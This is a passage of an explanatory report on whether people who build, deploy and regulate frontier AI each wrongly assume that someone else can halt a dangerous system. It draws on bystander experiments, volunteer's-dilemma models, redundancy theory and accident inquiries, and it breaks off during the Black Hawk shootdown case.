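# Do the people who build, deploy and regulate frontier AI each think someone else can stop it?

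## The claim, the people involved and the rival explanations

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The labs sell access to their models to other organisations, which build them into products, and several governments have begun to regulate the business. At each stage from the first training run to daily use, someone could in principle stop a model's development or use.

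The claim is that the people who build, deploy and regulate frontier AI each believe someone else can stop a dangerous system. Lab researchers may think their executives or the government can stop it. Executives may think regulators can, regulators may think the labs can, and businesses that use a model may think the company that made it can. If they are wrong, a danger that many people have noticed can go unstopped because everyone assumes someone else is able to stop it. No study so far appears to measure this belief directly. The evidence is circumstantial, and much of it also fits other explanations: people may be afraid to speak, may profit from continuing, or may know that nobody can stop.

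### From training to use

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the development of a machine-learning system as a pipeline involving several groups. One group frames the task and gathers the data. Another chooses the type of model and how to train it, often using components that a different company built. Developers then run the training many times and keep the version that scores best on a measure they have picked. After release, another group monitors how the model behaves. The early stages often repeat, so it is not always obvious when someone should object.

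Researchers and engineers do most of the building at a frontier lab and are usually the first to see odd behaviour. Executives decide how much to spend, when to begin a large training run and when to release the result. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, but it depends on management for most of what it knows. External evaluators test the lab's models or review its safety decisions. Deployers, such as banks or hospitals, use another company's model in their own products or work and choose which files and accounts it may access. Regulators write rules, demand information and, where the law allows, order changes.

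The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to build in a way to interrupt them, and it requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to think the system poses a risk. But Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. An engineer in either organisation can know that a stop button exists and still assume that pressing it is someone else's job.

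### The power to stop

A person has the power to stop an AI system if they have the authority, technical means, information and time to halt its training, testing, release or use before harm occurs. Authority means that they may order the halt without needing anyone else's approval. Technical means are whatever makes the order take effect. For an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions, these means can be ordinary. Perez mentions revoking a credential, closing an account and severing a connection. Information means knowing both that something is wrong and that it is serious. Time is the interval between learning this and the harm.

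A group that lacks any one of the four cannot stop the system, however much it has of the others. The four are also easily divided among different people. In *Designing Responsibility*, an analysis of organisational disasters, Thompson (2017) observes that people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those who had the power may not have known about it.

Perez splits information into the evidence that justifies a halt and the question of whose knowledge counts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds independence to information, authority and time. Independence is better treated separately here because it concerns motive, which some of the rival explanations depend on. Someone whose salary depends on a launch may have every means of stopping it and still let it go ahead.

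Perez's study gives a rough estimate of how often the power to stop an AI system is incomplete. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a collection of documented harms, under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing part of that power varied with the type of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. For vehicles, robots and agents, the technical capacity was mostly absent. The data do not show what anyone believed at the time about other people's powers, and a collection of harms leaves out the systems that someone halted early.

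The belief gap is how much power to stop an AI system one group thinks another has, minus how much the other group actually has. Authority has no unit of measurement, so the believed and actual power have to be compared part by part. Suppose a hospital assumes that its supplier will notice if an AI scheduling assistant goes wrong, and can switch it off. The supplier has the contractual right and the switch, but it never sees the hospital's records and would learn of a problem only if the hospital complained, so the gap is in information. If the hospital knew this, the gap would be zero, and if it thought the supplier had no switch, the gap on that point would be negative.

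Relying on others can be reasonable. Engineers build redundancy, meaning several checks on the same risk, so that one can catch what another misses. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports that AI developers now combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Anyone who knows about those layers has some reason to worry less. But their reliance becomes a problem if the layer they count on cannot halt anything, or if the people who run it are in turn counting on them.

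### Can, will and watching

Only a mistake about whether others can stop a system is a belief gap. People can easily confuse the belief that others can stop it with the belief that they will, or that they are watching. An engineer who rightly thinks the chief executive could cancel a launch, but wrongly expects it to happen, has misjudged the chief executive's motives. Another engineer might take comfort from the presence of external evaluators while knowing that they have no right to block anything, and that engineer has made no mistake about power.

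In the best-known experiment on bystanders, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students alone in separate rooms connected by intercom and played a recording in which a fellow student seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent reported the emergency before the victim's speech ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané attribute this to diffusion of responsibility. They suggest that each person feels less obliged to act because the group shares both the duty to help and any blame for not helping, and that a bystander who cannot see the others may suppose that "somebody else must be doing something."

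The students knew little except that others were listening. In one variation, they believed that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward and so was better able to help than they were. This made no detectable difference to how fast they responded. Only five students took part in that variation, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that knowing of other witnesses can be enough to slow people down, whatever they think those witnesses can do. If the same holds in an AI company, staff could be slow to act without holding any false belief about who has the power to stop.

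### Pluralistic ignorance and many hands

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, such as "my colleagues think the regulator can block this release". A whole group can hold mistaken second-order beliefs, an error that the social psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport named pluralistic ignorance in 1931. Katz had surveyed American college students and found that most white fraternity members privately had no objection to admitting members of racial minorities, yet consistently voted to exclude them. Those with no objection were the majority but believed they were the minority, as Miller recounts in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023).

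Miller and Prentice (1994), in *Collective Errors and Errors about the Collective*, define pluralistic ignorance by the mistaken assumption that one's own beliefs, perceptions and feelings differ from those of one's peers. The term applies when most members of a group, not just one, misjudge what the others privately think, usually because everyone's outward behaviour hides it. People in a crowd, for example, try to look calm and assume that everyone else's calm is genuine. The students on the intercom could not see one another, so calm faces could not have misled them, and diffusion of responsibility better describes what they did.

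Pluralistic ignorance means misjudging what others in one's own group privately think, while a belief gap is a mistake about the powers of a different group, so either can occur alone. A lab's staff could all be wrong about a regulator's powers while knowing what their colleagues think. The two mistakes could also interact. If every researcher privately doubts that anyone is in control but takes the others' calm as a sign that they know of some safeguard, pluralistic ignorance will sustain a false belief about the safeguard.

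The problem of many hands is the difficulty of deciding, after a harm, which of the many people who contributed to it should answer for it. Thompson (1980) introduced it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, arguing that so many officials contribute to government decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, add that developers now build on ready-made models that are themselves the work of many hands. The problem can arise even if everyone knew all along who was able to prevent the harm. One remedy is a decision owner, a named person who has authority over a decision and answers for it.

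Unclear responsibility can lead to false beliefs about control. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) map the duties around safety-critical AI systems and look for those that are unassigned, shared by several parties or never communicated. Two parties who share a duty each have a plausible reason to leave it to the other, and if nobody holds the duty, both may be relying on a check that does not exist.

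### Four explanations of the same inaction

Suppose a lab releases a system that turns out to be dangerous, and nobody stopped it. The simplest possibility is that nobody saw the danger. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarises Latané and Darley's account of how bystanders come to help, in which a person must first notice the event, then interpret it as an emergency, and then decide whether it is their responsibility to act. An investigator therefore has to establish that people noticed and understood the danger before asking why they held back. If people did understand it, there are four rival explanations for why they didn't act.

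They may have held a false belief about others' control. Researchers could test this by asking them, before anything goes wrong, who could halt the system and how, then comparing the answers with the statutes, the contracts and the actual switches. Evidence for this explanation would include people naming a particular body and crediting it with a power it lacks. The evidence would be stronger if they behaved differently once corrected, for example, if an engineer who learned that the evaluators cannot block a release took the concern to the board instead. Asking people after the event is less reliable. Darley and Latané's students said that the presence of other listeners had not affected their behaviour, but fewer of them responded when they thought others were listening.

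They may instead have believed, correctly, that nobody can stop alone. A lab can halt its own model but not a rival's, and lab leaders calling for a slower pace in September 2026 described the difficulty that way, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. It may well be true that nobody can stop the whole race alone, but that is no reason to think a lab cannot switch off a system running on its own machines. If this explanation is right, people will describe everyone's powers accurately, correcting their beliefs will change nothing, and they will hold back only once rivals make binding commitments to do the same. The excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will" fits this explanation. People who use it expect somebody else to cause the harm, whereas people with the belief gap think somebody else can prevent it. Thompson objects that if the excuse clears one person,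 it clears everyone else too, leaving no one responsible.

People may also know that they have the power to call a halt and choose not to use it because of their incentives. If so, minutes, messages or testimony would show that they considered a halt and weighed it against revenue, a competitive lead or political trouble. Better information about who controls what would not change their decision, though different incentives might. Their public statements are hard to distinguish from those of people who sincerely believe that stopping alone is futile, because anyone unwilling to pause can say that a pause would achieve nothing. Their behavior when a halt needs no rival's cooperation is more revealing, for example whether they delay their own product to repair a known fault. So is whether they support or resist rules that would bind everyone.

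The remaining explanation is that an employee sees the danger and knows who could stop it, but stays silent for fear of losing a job or reputation. If so, private statements should differ from public ones, and more people should give warnings when they can do so anonymously or with protection from retaliation. Stop-work authority, a rule that lets any worker halt an operation they think unsafe without being punished, should change behaviour much more if fear is the cause than if people sincerely believe someone else is dealing with the danger.

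Fear can produce false beliefs as well as silence. Miller describes a 1987 experiment in which confused participants admitted that embarrassment had kept them from asking for help, but thought the others had kept quiet because they understood. In the same way, an employee could take a frightened colleague's silence as evidence that all is well. Embarrassment in front of an experimenter is much milder than the risk of dismissal, so the experiment shows how the mistake arises but not how common it would be in a company.

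### The mirror-image error

People can also underestimate their own power. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. Perez uses the case to show that even the simplest stop can fail. Everyone who passed had the authority, the means and the time to stop the escalator, and McCluskey was in plain view. The two who pulled at him had evidently seen that something was wrong, so it seems more likely that they overlooked the button than that they didn't care, though the video can't show what they were thinking.

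In organisations, the words "I had no choice" may conceal the same error. Thompson advises against taking officials literally when they say this, because they usually mean that they did not choose which options they had. Thompson suggests that American regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but that they had the authority to insist on more spending on safety. A deployer is in a similar position if it cannot alter a model but can cut off the model's access to the deployer's accounts.

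Underrating one's own power to stop a system leads to the same inaction as overrating someone else's. The two errors may well occur together, since a person who is sure that the regulator can step in has little reason to find out what they could halt themselves. An executive who says that only the government can stop a system may be wrong about the government, the company, or both, and finding out which requires a separate question about each.

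## Models and experiments on relying on others to act

Psychologists and economists have for decades studied situations in which any one person could prevent a harm but each would rather someone else did it. They use simple mathematical models and experiments, mostly on students, and hardly any of the work concerns AI. It still helps with two questions about the belief gap: how much people must rely on others before a danger goes unaddressed, and whether that reliance requires a mistaken belief. Often it doesn't, since people hold back even when they know exactly what everyone else can do.

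### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game that models this problem. N people each decide whether to act, without knowing what the others will choose. If at least one acts, everyone gains b. Anyone who acts also loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything. A person alone should act, because b − c is better than nothing, but in a group each person would prefer that somebody else act.

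If the players could talk, they might appoint one person to act. That arrangement would hold because the appointed person would lose the benefit by backing out and the others would gain nothing by joining in. Strangers who cannot talk have no way to pick that person. If they all reason alike, they end up in a mixed equilibrium, where each acts with some probability p and nobody could do better by choosing differently.

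Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, derives p by comparing the two choices. Acting yields b − c for certain. Not acting yields b unless all N − 1 others also fail to act, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). In equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same, or everyone would switch to the better one:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b, so the probability that none of a person's companions acts equals the ratio of cost to benefit, whatever the size of the group. The probability that this person also fails to act is 1 − p, or (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). Multiplying the two gives the probability that nobody acts, (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

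If acting costs a fifth of what it gains each person, the results are as follows.

| People able to act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |

As the group grows, the figure in the last column approaches 20 per cent. Adding people who could help makes help less likely, because each one gives the others more reason to wait.

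Every player in this equilibrium is right about the others, so the model produces inaction without any belief gap. The amount of inaction depends on the ratio of what a player loses by acting to b, which is what the outcome is worth to that player. At a ratio of one to a hundred, a group of any size fails to act less than 1 per cent of the time. A dangerous AI system may not fall in that range, even if its harm would far exceed the trouble of stopping it, because b measures only the value to the person deciding. A researcher who would lose a career by objecting, and who thinks mainly of their own share of the benefit, faces a high ratio however large the danger is to everyone else.

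### Adding a mistaken belief

Suppose the ratio is still 0.2 and four parties could each halt a system: a lab's researchers, its executives, a deployer and a regulator. Each believes there is a 90 per cent chance that one of the others will do it. Acting then makes a difference only in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, so it is worth 0.1b. That is less than the 0.2b each party would lose by acting, so none of them acts. With accurate beliefs, each would have put the chance at 80 per cent, and the group would have failed about 12 per cent of the time. Overestimating the chance by ten percentage points makes failure certain. The change is this abrupt because everyone in the model is identical. In a real group, some people would lose less by acting or have stronger doubts that others will act, and a few of them would probably still act.

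A party can also be wrong about whether the others are able to act, and this causes similar damage to being wrong about what they will do. Suppose only one party can stop the system. If it knows this, it is certain to act. If it wrongly believes that four others have the same power, it will behave like a player in a group of five and act with a probability of 33 per cent, so about two times in three nobody stops the system.

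Darley and Latané's seizure experiment had much the same structure. As Kopányi-Peuker notes, each group contained only one real subject, so a student who left the emergency to the other listeners was relying on help that did not exist. Students were much less likely to report the seizure when they thought others could hear it, which shows how much a false belief about others can affect whether people act. But the experimenters had planted that belief, so the result does not show how often people form such beliefs on their own. Students who correctly believed that four others were listening might have held back just as much.

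### Real groups do better than the model

In equilibrium, larger groups should be more likely to have no volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker tested this with 648 people at the universities of Amsterdam and Valencia, who each played the game once. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. In groups of three at the lower cost, 31 per cent of people volunteered, almost exactly the equilibrium rate, and 67 per cent of groups had a volunteer. At the higher cost, only 41 per cent of groups did. Contrary to the prediction, larger groups did better. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, and in groups of about 100, roughly a fifth of players volunteered, though the equilibrium rate is below 1 per cent. The results for groups of 39 and about 100 come from only one group of each size at each cost.

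*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found the same pattern in groups of up to twelve. Individuals volunteered less often as their group grew, but groups with no volunteer became rarer. Goeree and colleagues attribute this to random variation in behaviour and to lasting differences between people, which mean that a large enough group usually includes someone who will volunteer rather than wait.

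*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) measured the harm from waiting in a game where a "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to end the loss. When only one bystander could help, 60.7 per cent helped at once. With two bystanders the figure fell to 17.9 per cent, and with four to 11.1 per cent. Most of the others waited a few seconds in the hope that someone else would help first. Eventually, 75 per cent of victims with one bystander got help, compared with 92.9 per cent of those with two and 98.2 per cent of those with four. But a victim with a lone bystander was much more likely to get help immediately. In another experiment that Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes in which any member could make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84 per cent of the groups made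 the investment, and two thirds of those did so in the last moments. People who know the deadline can safely wait until it is near, but staff watching an AI system misbehave may not know how long they have.

Participants in the clock game knew exactly how much the victim was losing and how many people could help, so they could not have thought the situation was harmless or been wrong about anyone's ability to help. Campos-Mercade concludes that they were acting strategically, accepting that the victim should be helped but in effect bargaining over who would pay.

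In a companion paper by the same economist, *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), participants could pay 3 euros to give a stranger 5 euros, alone or in groups of two or three in which one payment was enough. People who had already shown that they would pay when alone became less likely to pay in a group if they knew that most of their potential partners had done the same. A willing person in a group where few others would help knows that it is up to them, but when nearly everyone is willing, each can reasonably expect another to step in, so sometimes nobody helps.

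The pattern also appears in 80 earlier bystander studies that Campos-Mercade reanalysed. In 48 of them a group was more likely than a lone bystander to help, and in 32 the lone bystander was. The lone bystander tended to be more likely to help where about 80 per cent or more of people would help when alone. Campos-Mercade applies this to whistleblowing. Several witnesses are more likely than one to produce a report if few workers would risk retaliation, but less likely if most would. A lab that recruits conscientious people may therefore be more prone than one that doesn't to having witnesses wait for each other to speak, at least where nobody has a specific duty to do so.

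Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly suggests that people do help when others are present. Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied surveillance footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Campos-Mercade reports that larger groups were on average more likely to help.

These results weaken any general claim that giving more parties the power to stop a system makes everyone less safe. But nearly all of them come from situations in which every bystander could help. A large group then makes up for each member's reluctance by containing more potential rescuers. That compensation is lost when the extra members only seem able to help. If five parties seem able to halt a system but only one can, the other four add no potential rescuers and still give that one a reason to wait.

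### When nobody looks worried

Everyone in the clock game knew there was a problem, but in Latané and Darley's other well-known experiment of 1968 the problem was ambiguous. Students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke seeped in through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. Three students acting independently at that rate would have produced a report 98 per cent of the time, but somebody reported the smoke in only 38 per cent of the groups of three. Of the students who sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, told to ignore the smoke, 10 per cent reported it.

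A fire would have endangered the students in the waiting room too, so they were not leaving a stranger's rescue to others. They could see one another, and many afterwards explained the smoke as steam or air-conditioning vapour. Pluralistic ignorance fits this better than the volunteer's dilemma does, because each student took the others' composure as evidence that nothing was wrong. The same could happen fairly easily at an AI company, because odd behaviour in a model is usually ambiguous when it first appears, and whoever notices it will see colleagues calmly working.

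Pluralistic ignorance can also last for months among people who know each other well. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported surveys in which Princeton University students were, on average, less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the typical student was. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had misjudged. Universities have since tried to correct such errors by publishing the true figures. The students in those surveys did not have to judge whether someone else, such as the dean, could stop the drinking, which would be the equivalent of a belief gap.

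### Checks that rely on one another

Engineers often calculate the value of redundancy by multiplying failure rates. If four independent checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous faults, all four together will miss 0.01 per cent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to post more guards at nuclear sites on roughly this reasoning. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could make the sites less secure.

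Sagan points out that guards, unlike machine parts, know they have colleagues and may slacken because of it, which he calls social shirking. Suppose mutual reliance makes each of the four checks miss 60 per cent of faults. Together they then miss about 13 per cent, which is worse than the 10 per cent that one attentive checker would miss. Attention would have to fall a long way for this to happen, since four checks remain better than one attentive checker until each misses more than 56 per cent. A smaller decline does harm by leaving people overconfident. If each check misses 30 per cent, the four together miss about 0.8 per cent, which is still very good but about eighty times the 0.01 per cent everyone is counting on.

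*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) shows that the benefit of adding guards depends heavily on how much each one slackens as the force grows, which is a matter of guesswork. Sagan's illustrative model starts with one guard who is 75 per cent effective and takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each one added. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84 per cent, and useless with six. When Bunn replaced the subtraction with a proportional cut of 15 per cent for each guard added, effectiveness peaked at about 92 per cent with five guards and then declined only slowly. With a 5 per cent cut, it rose to almost 100 per cent and stayed there. Bunn found no public data to settle which assumption is right. The proportional versions seem more plausible, as Bunn argues, because experienced people all over the world keep hiring large guard forces.

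Having more colleagues can also make people braver. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said attackers would outgun them, and that they would probably run and expected their colleagues to run too. If there were more guards, all of them might stand and fight. This reverses the volunteer's dilemma, because no guard can succeed alone. An engineer who thinks one objection would be enough may leave it to a colleague, but one who thinks it will take ten signatures will be more willing to sign if the other nine seem likely to.

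Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models when shirking outweighs the benefit of adding people to a team. Each member chooses how carefully to watch for an error. Watching more carefully takes more effort, but every member suffers a penalty if the error goes unnoticed. In the model, adding members always makes each one less careful, but whether the whole team becomes less reliable depends on how much effort people save by relaxing. If halving one's own miss rate always takes the same amount of extra effort, Cheng's equations imply that a team of two and a team of twenty are equally likely to miss the error, because the reduced care exactly offsets the added members. Larger teams are more reliable if the first small lapse saves most of the effort, since people then relax only a little, and less reliable if relaxing further keeps saving a good deal of effort.

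Experiments have found that people can monitor less carefully when they share the task. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) reported that people checked an automated system less when a second person was also monitoring it. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects, and told half of them that a robot had already inspected the boards. Near the end, the robot missed five defects. People who thought they were working with the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone, although both groups searched for about as long. The people working with the robot had seen it do well until then, so they had some reason to trust it. They missed about 34 per cent of the five defects, roughly double the 16 per cent missed by people working alone. That difference is much too small to make four checks worse than one.

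Sagan thinks redundancy can fail through common-mode errors as well as shirking. A common-mode error is a single fault that disables every check at once. The NASA report *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states that a system fails at least as often as its backups' shared cause of failure occurs, however many backups there are. If a lab's safety team, its board and a regulator all read the same test results, and those results are misleading 2 per cent of the time, the three will miss at least 2 per cent of dangers, however diligent they are.

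People may also use up a safety margin by taking more risk, which Sagan calls overcompensation. After American law required childproof caps on aspirin bottles, more children suffered poisoning, because parents left the bottles out of the medicine cabinet. Sagan explains the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in the same way, as the result of misplaced confidence in a backup seal. Of these mechanisms, overcompensation comes closest to a belief gap, because it depends on people overrating a safeguard, while shirking does not.

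### Too many people able to stop

Giving more people the power to stop can also lead to too many stops. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a group in which any member can launch a project alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each makes some error in judging the project's value. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic member favours it, and in a large group that member is likely to be too optimistic. In their example, the project's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly approve the project about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one would approve it is about 50 per cent.

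The same arithmetic applies in reverse if any one member can block a project. About half the time, at least one of four well-meaning veto holders would block a project with a true value of +1. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If researchers, executives, deployers and regulators could each halt a harmless AI model on their own judgement, one of them often would.

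Bostrom and colleagues get the opposite result from Diekmann because they make different assumptions. Their agents lose nothing by acting and, unless advised otherwise, ignore what the others might do. In the volunteer's dilemma, whoever acts bears a loss, and each player considers what the others might do. Which model fits an AI company depends largely on how much the person who orders a halt would lose. An engineer who risks dismissal is closer to Diekmann's player, and a regulator who would be blamed for an accident but not for a delay is closer to a veto holder under the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse for irreversible actions. A pause in training is usually easier to reverse than a release.

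They recommend that people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, by pooling their information, holding a vote, deferring to an institution with authority over the matter, or demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, a person who shares the power to launch a project with three others should go ahead only if they estimate its value at more than 1, whereas a person deciding alone could act on any estimate above zero.

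This advice could go badly wrong among people who are relying on each other to act. It treats the inaction of others as a sign that they have looked at the evidence and reached a different conclusion. If they have kept quiet because they expect somebody else to deal with the problem, their silence doesn't show what they think of the evidence, so it gives a worried person no reason to defer to them. Pooling information avoids this mistake because people have to say what they think before anyone defers.

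Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissenters acting alone, and that Daniel Ellsberg might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American policy in Vietnam, if he had followed their principle. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. The right amount of caution thus depends on whether a particular organisation already stops too much or too little. Perez's incidents can't show which is true, because a collection of harms would contain few unnecessary halts even if such halts were common.

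### Choices that seem to make no difference

In the volunteer's dilemma, one person can prevent the harm, whereas in other cases one person can cause it and everyone must refrain to prevent it. A race between AI labs is such a case if any one of them could release a dangerous system. Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (a decision is pivotal if it changes the outcome), gave students in Bonn such a choice. In one condition, each student could take 10 euros and have a healthy laboratory mouse gassed, or refuse the money and save it. In the other, eight students decided simultaneously for eight mice, and all the mice died if even one student took the money. Laboratories would otherwise have killed all these mice as surplus, so the experiment saved some, though the students learned this only afterwards.

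When deciding alone, 46.0 per cent of students chose money over a mouse's life. In groups, 58.6 per cent did, and every mouse in every group died. Their choices closely tracked how much influence they believed they had. Of the 17 students who expected everyone else in their group to refuse the money, only one took it. Each ten-point rise in the chance students gave that their own choice would decide the outcome was associated with an 8.4-point fall in the share who chose to kill.

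A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. The share who kept the money was 39.7 per cent among people deciding alone, 58.3 per cent in groups of eight deciding simultaneously, and 72.1 per cent when the eight decided in turn and could see earlier choices. Falk, Neuber and Szech published the work in 2020 under the same title.

The prediction that "someone else will do it anyway" was accurate in these experiments. If anything, the students overrated their influence. Half of those in the mouse groups thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that all seven others would refuse, but at the observed refusal rate the chance was about 0.2 per cent. In the charity experiment, learning how their group had fared gave students a more accurate view of their influence and made them more selfish in a second round, by 12.5 points when they decided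 simultaneously. Correcting AI staff's beliefs about control might therefore fail to make them act, because they might learn that their refusal would change nothing. However, about 18 per cent of the students in the mouse groups who thought they had no chance of being pivotal still refused the money.

People sometimes delegate a decision to avoid being blamed for it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let participants choose a fair or an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to someone else. Those affected could then punish whomever they held responsible. Delegating shifted the punishment to the other person, and Bartling and Fischbacher conclude that this can be a strong motive to delegate. A later experiment, *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, found that people could escape blame even by delegating to an intermediary who had no power over the outcome.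 An executive who refers a difficult release decision to an advisory committee might escape blame in the same way. Outsiders might overrate the committee's power even if the executive does not, so the executive has an incentive to act as if others were in control without believing that they are.

### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

These mechanisms can combine inside one organisation. The online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* imagines an AI company choosing between a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. A company guided only by money would take the gamble, because in financial terms the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. The essay argues that a company could make this choice even if every employee would rather lose the market share.

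If estimates of the danger vary at random and only people with low estimates accept jobs at an AI company, its staff will sincerely believe that the risk is acceptable. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, where selection also turns unbiased individual errors into a bias of the whole group. If the company replaces anyone who objects with someone who will comply, objecting alone achieves nothing, and employees would have to coordinate to have any effect. The essay also suggests that nobody may see the whole danger because different teams hold different parts of the evidence.

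Only the last of these could easily involve a belief gap, since each team could assume that another has the full picture and the authority to act on it. Biased hiring leads people to underestimate the danger, while potential dissenters are afraid and correctly believe that one person cannot stop the company. A commenter who works at OpenAI agreed that selective hiring is real and reported that colleagues do argue that "someone else would do it" if they didn't. The commenter doubted that split information matters much and thought that people rarely lose their jobs for caring about extinction. Another commenter suggested a motive missing from the essay: staff may think the risk worth taking because a less careful company would gain if theirs failed. These are a few people's impressions from an online discussion, and none describes an employee who relies on a regulator or a board to step in.

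### From strangers to professionals

Most participants in these experiments were strangers with equal roles, and nobody had a particular duty to act. Professionals do have duties, which should help. A named decision owner who knows that nobody else will act is in the first row of the volunteer's dilemma table, where the chance of inaction is zero. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much people wait for each other when jobs are well defined. They may not exaggerate it when a danger falls between jobs. Roles also let people claim that a danger is another department's responsibility, an excuse that strangers lack.

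Colleagues can also talk, which most experimenters forbid, and a short conversation may be enough to settle who will act. On the other hand, colleagues repeat the same decisions for years. In the circuit-board and charity experiments, people became less vigilant or less generous with experience, though behaviour over an hour in a laboratory is weak evidence about behaviour over a career. Participants also risked only a few euros, and it is hard to know how the ratio of loss to benefit changes when the loss is a job and the benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never happen.

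The experiments differ most from the AI industry in what people know. Falk and Szech made their participants answer control questions about the rules before starting, and everyone in the clock game knew how many others could help. AI researchers, executives and officials are not given a list of who can halt a model and how. Such experiments can measure how people behave when they hold a given belief about others' control, but not how many people in the industry hold a false belief about it.

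An experiment like the one Bunn suggested for nuclear guards would come closer to an answer. American nuclear plants already stage mock attacks with harmless weapons, and Bunn proposed using these exercises to test how guards' performance changes with the size of the guard force. An AI company could similarly ask everyone who they expect to halt the model in an emergency, then stage a fictitious one and time how long it takes somebody to halt it.

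## Accidents in which each party thought another was in control

Accident inquiries can show whether professionals form false beliefs about control outside experiments, because investigators ask the people involved what they knew and whom they were relying on. None of the four accidents below involved AI. False beliefs about what others knew or could do clearly contributed to the 1994 shootdown of two American helicopters and to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, engineers gave a clear warning and managers overruled it. The Piper Alpha oil platform fire is harder to classify.

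### The Black Hawk helicopters

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The lead pilot had mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, was overseeing both flights and knew that the Black Hawks had entered the zone. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, the fighter pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, but nobody told them about the helicopters.

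The pilots could have stopped the attack by taking a second look, and the controllers could have stopped it by mentioning the Black Hawks. The AWACS also carried an officer called the Airborne Command Element, who had the authority to forbid an attack. Standing orders required pilots to tell this officer about any unidentified aircraft. A week earlier, an officer in the same post had called off an F-15 attack on an Iraqi aircraft, though the pilots ignored several orders before they complied.

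On 14 April the command officer heard about the interception and did not intervene. In later testimony, the officer described expecting the pilots to announce their intentions or ask for guidance, and having no idea they would act so quickly. The pilots did not ask, but the Air Force's accident board thought they had reason to believe the officer was listening. They may therefore have taken the officer's silence as consent, while the officer took theirs to mean that nothing was about to happen.

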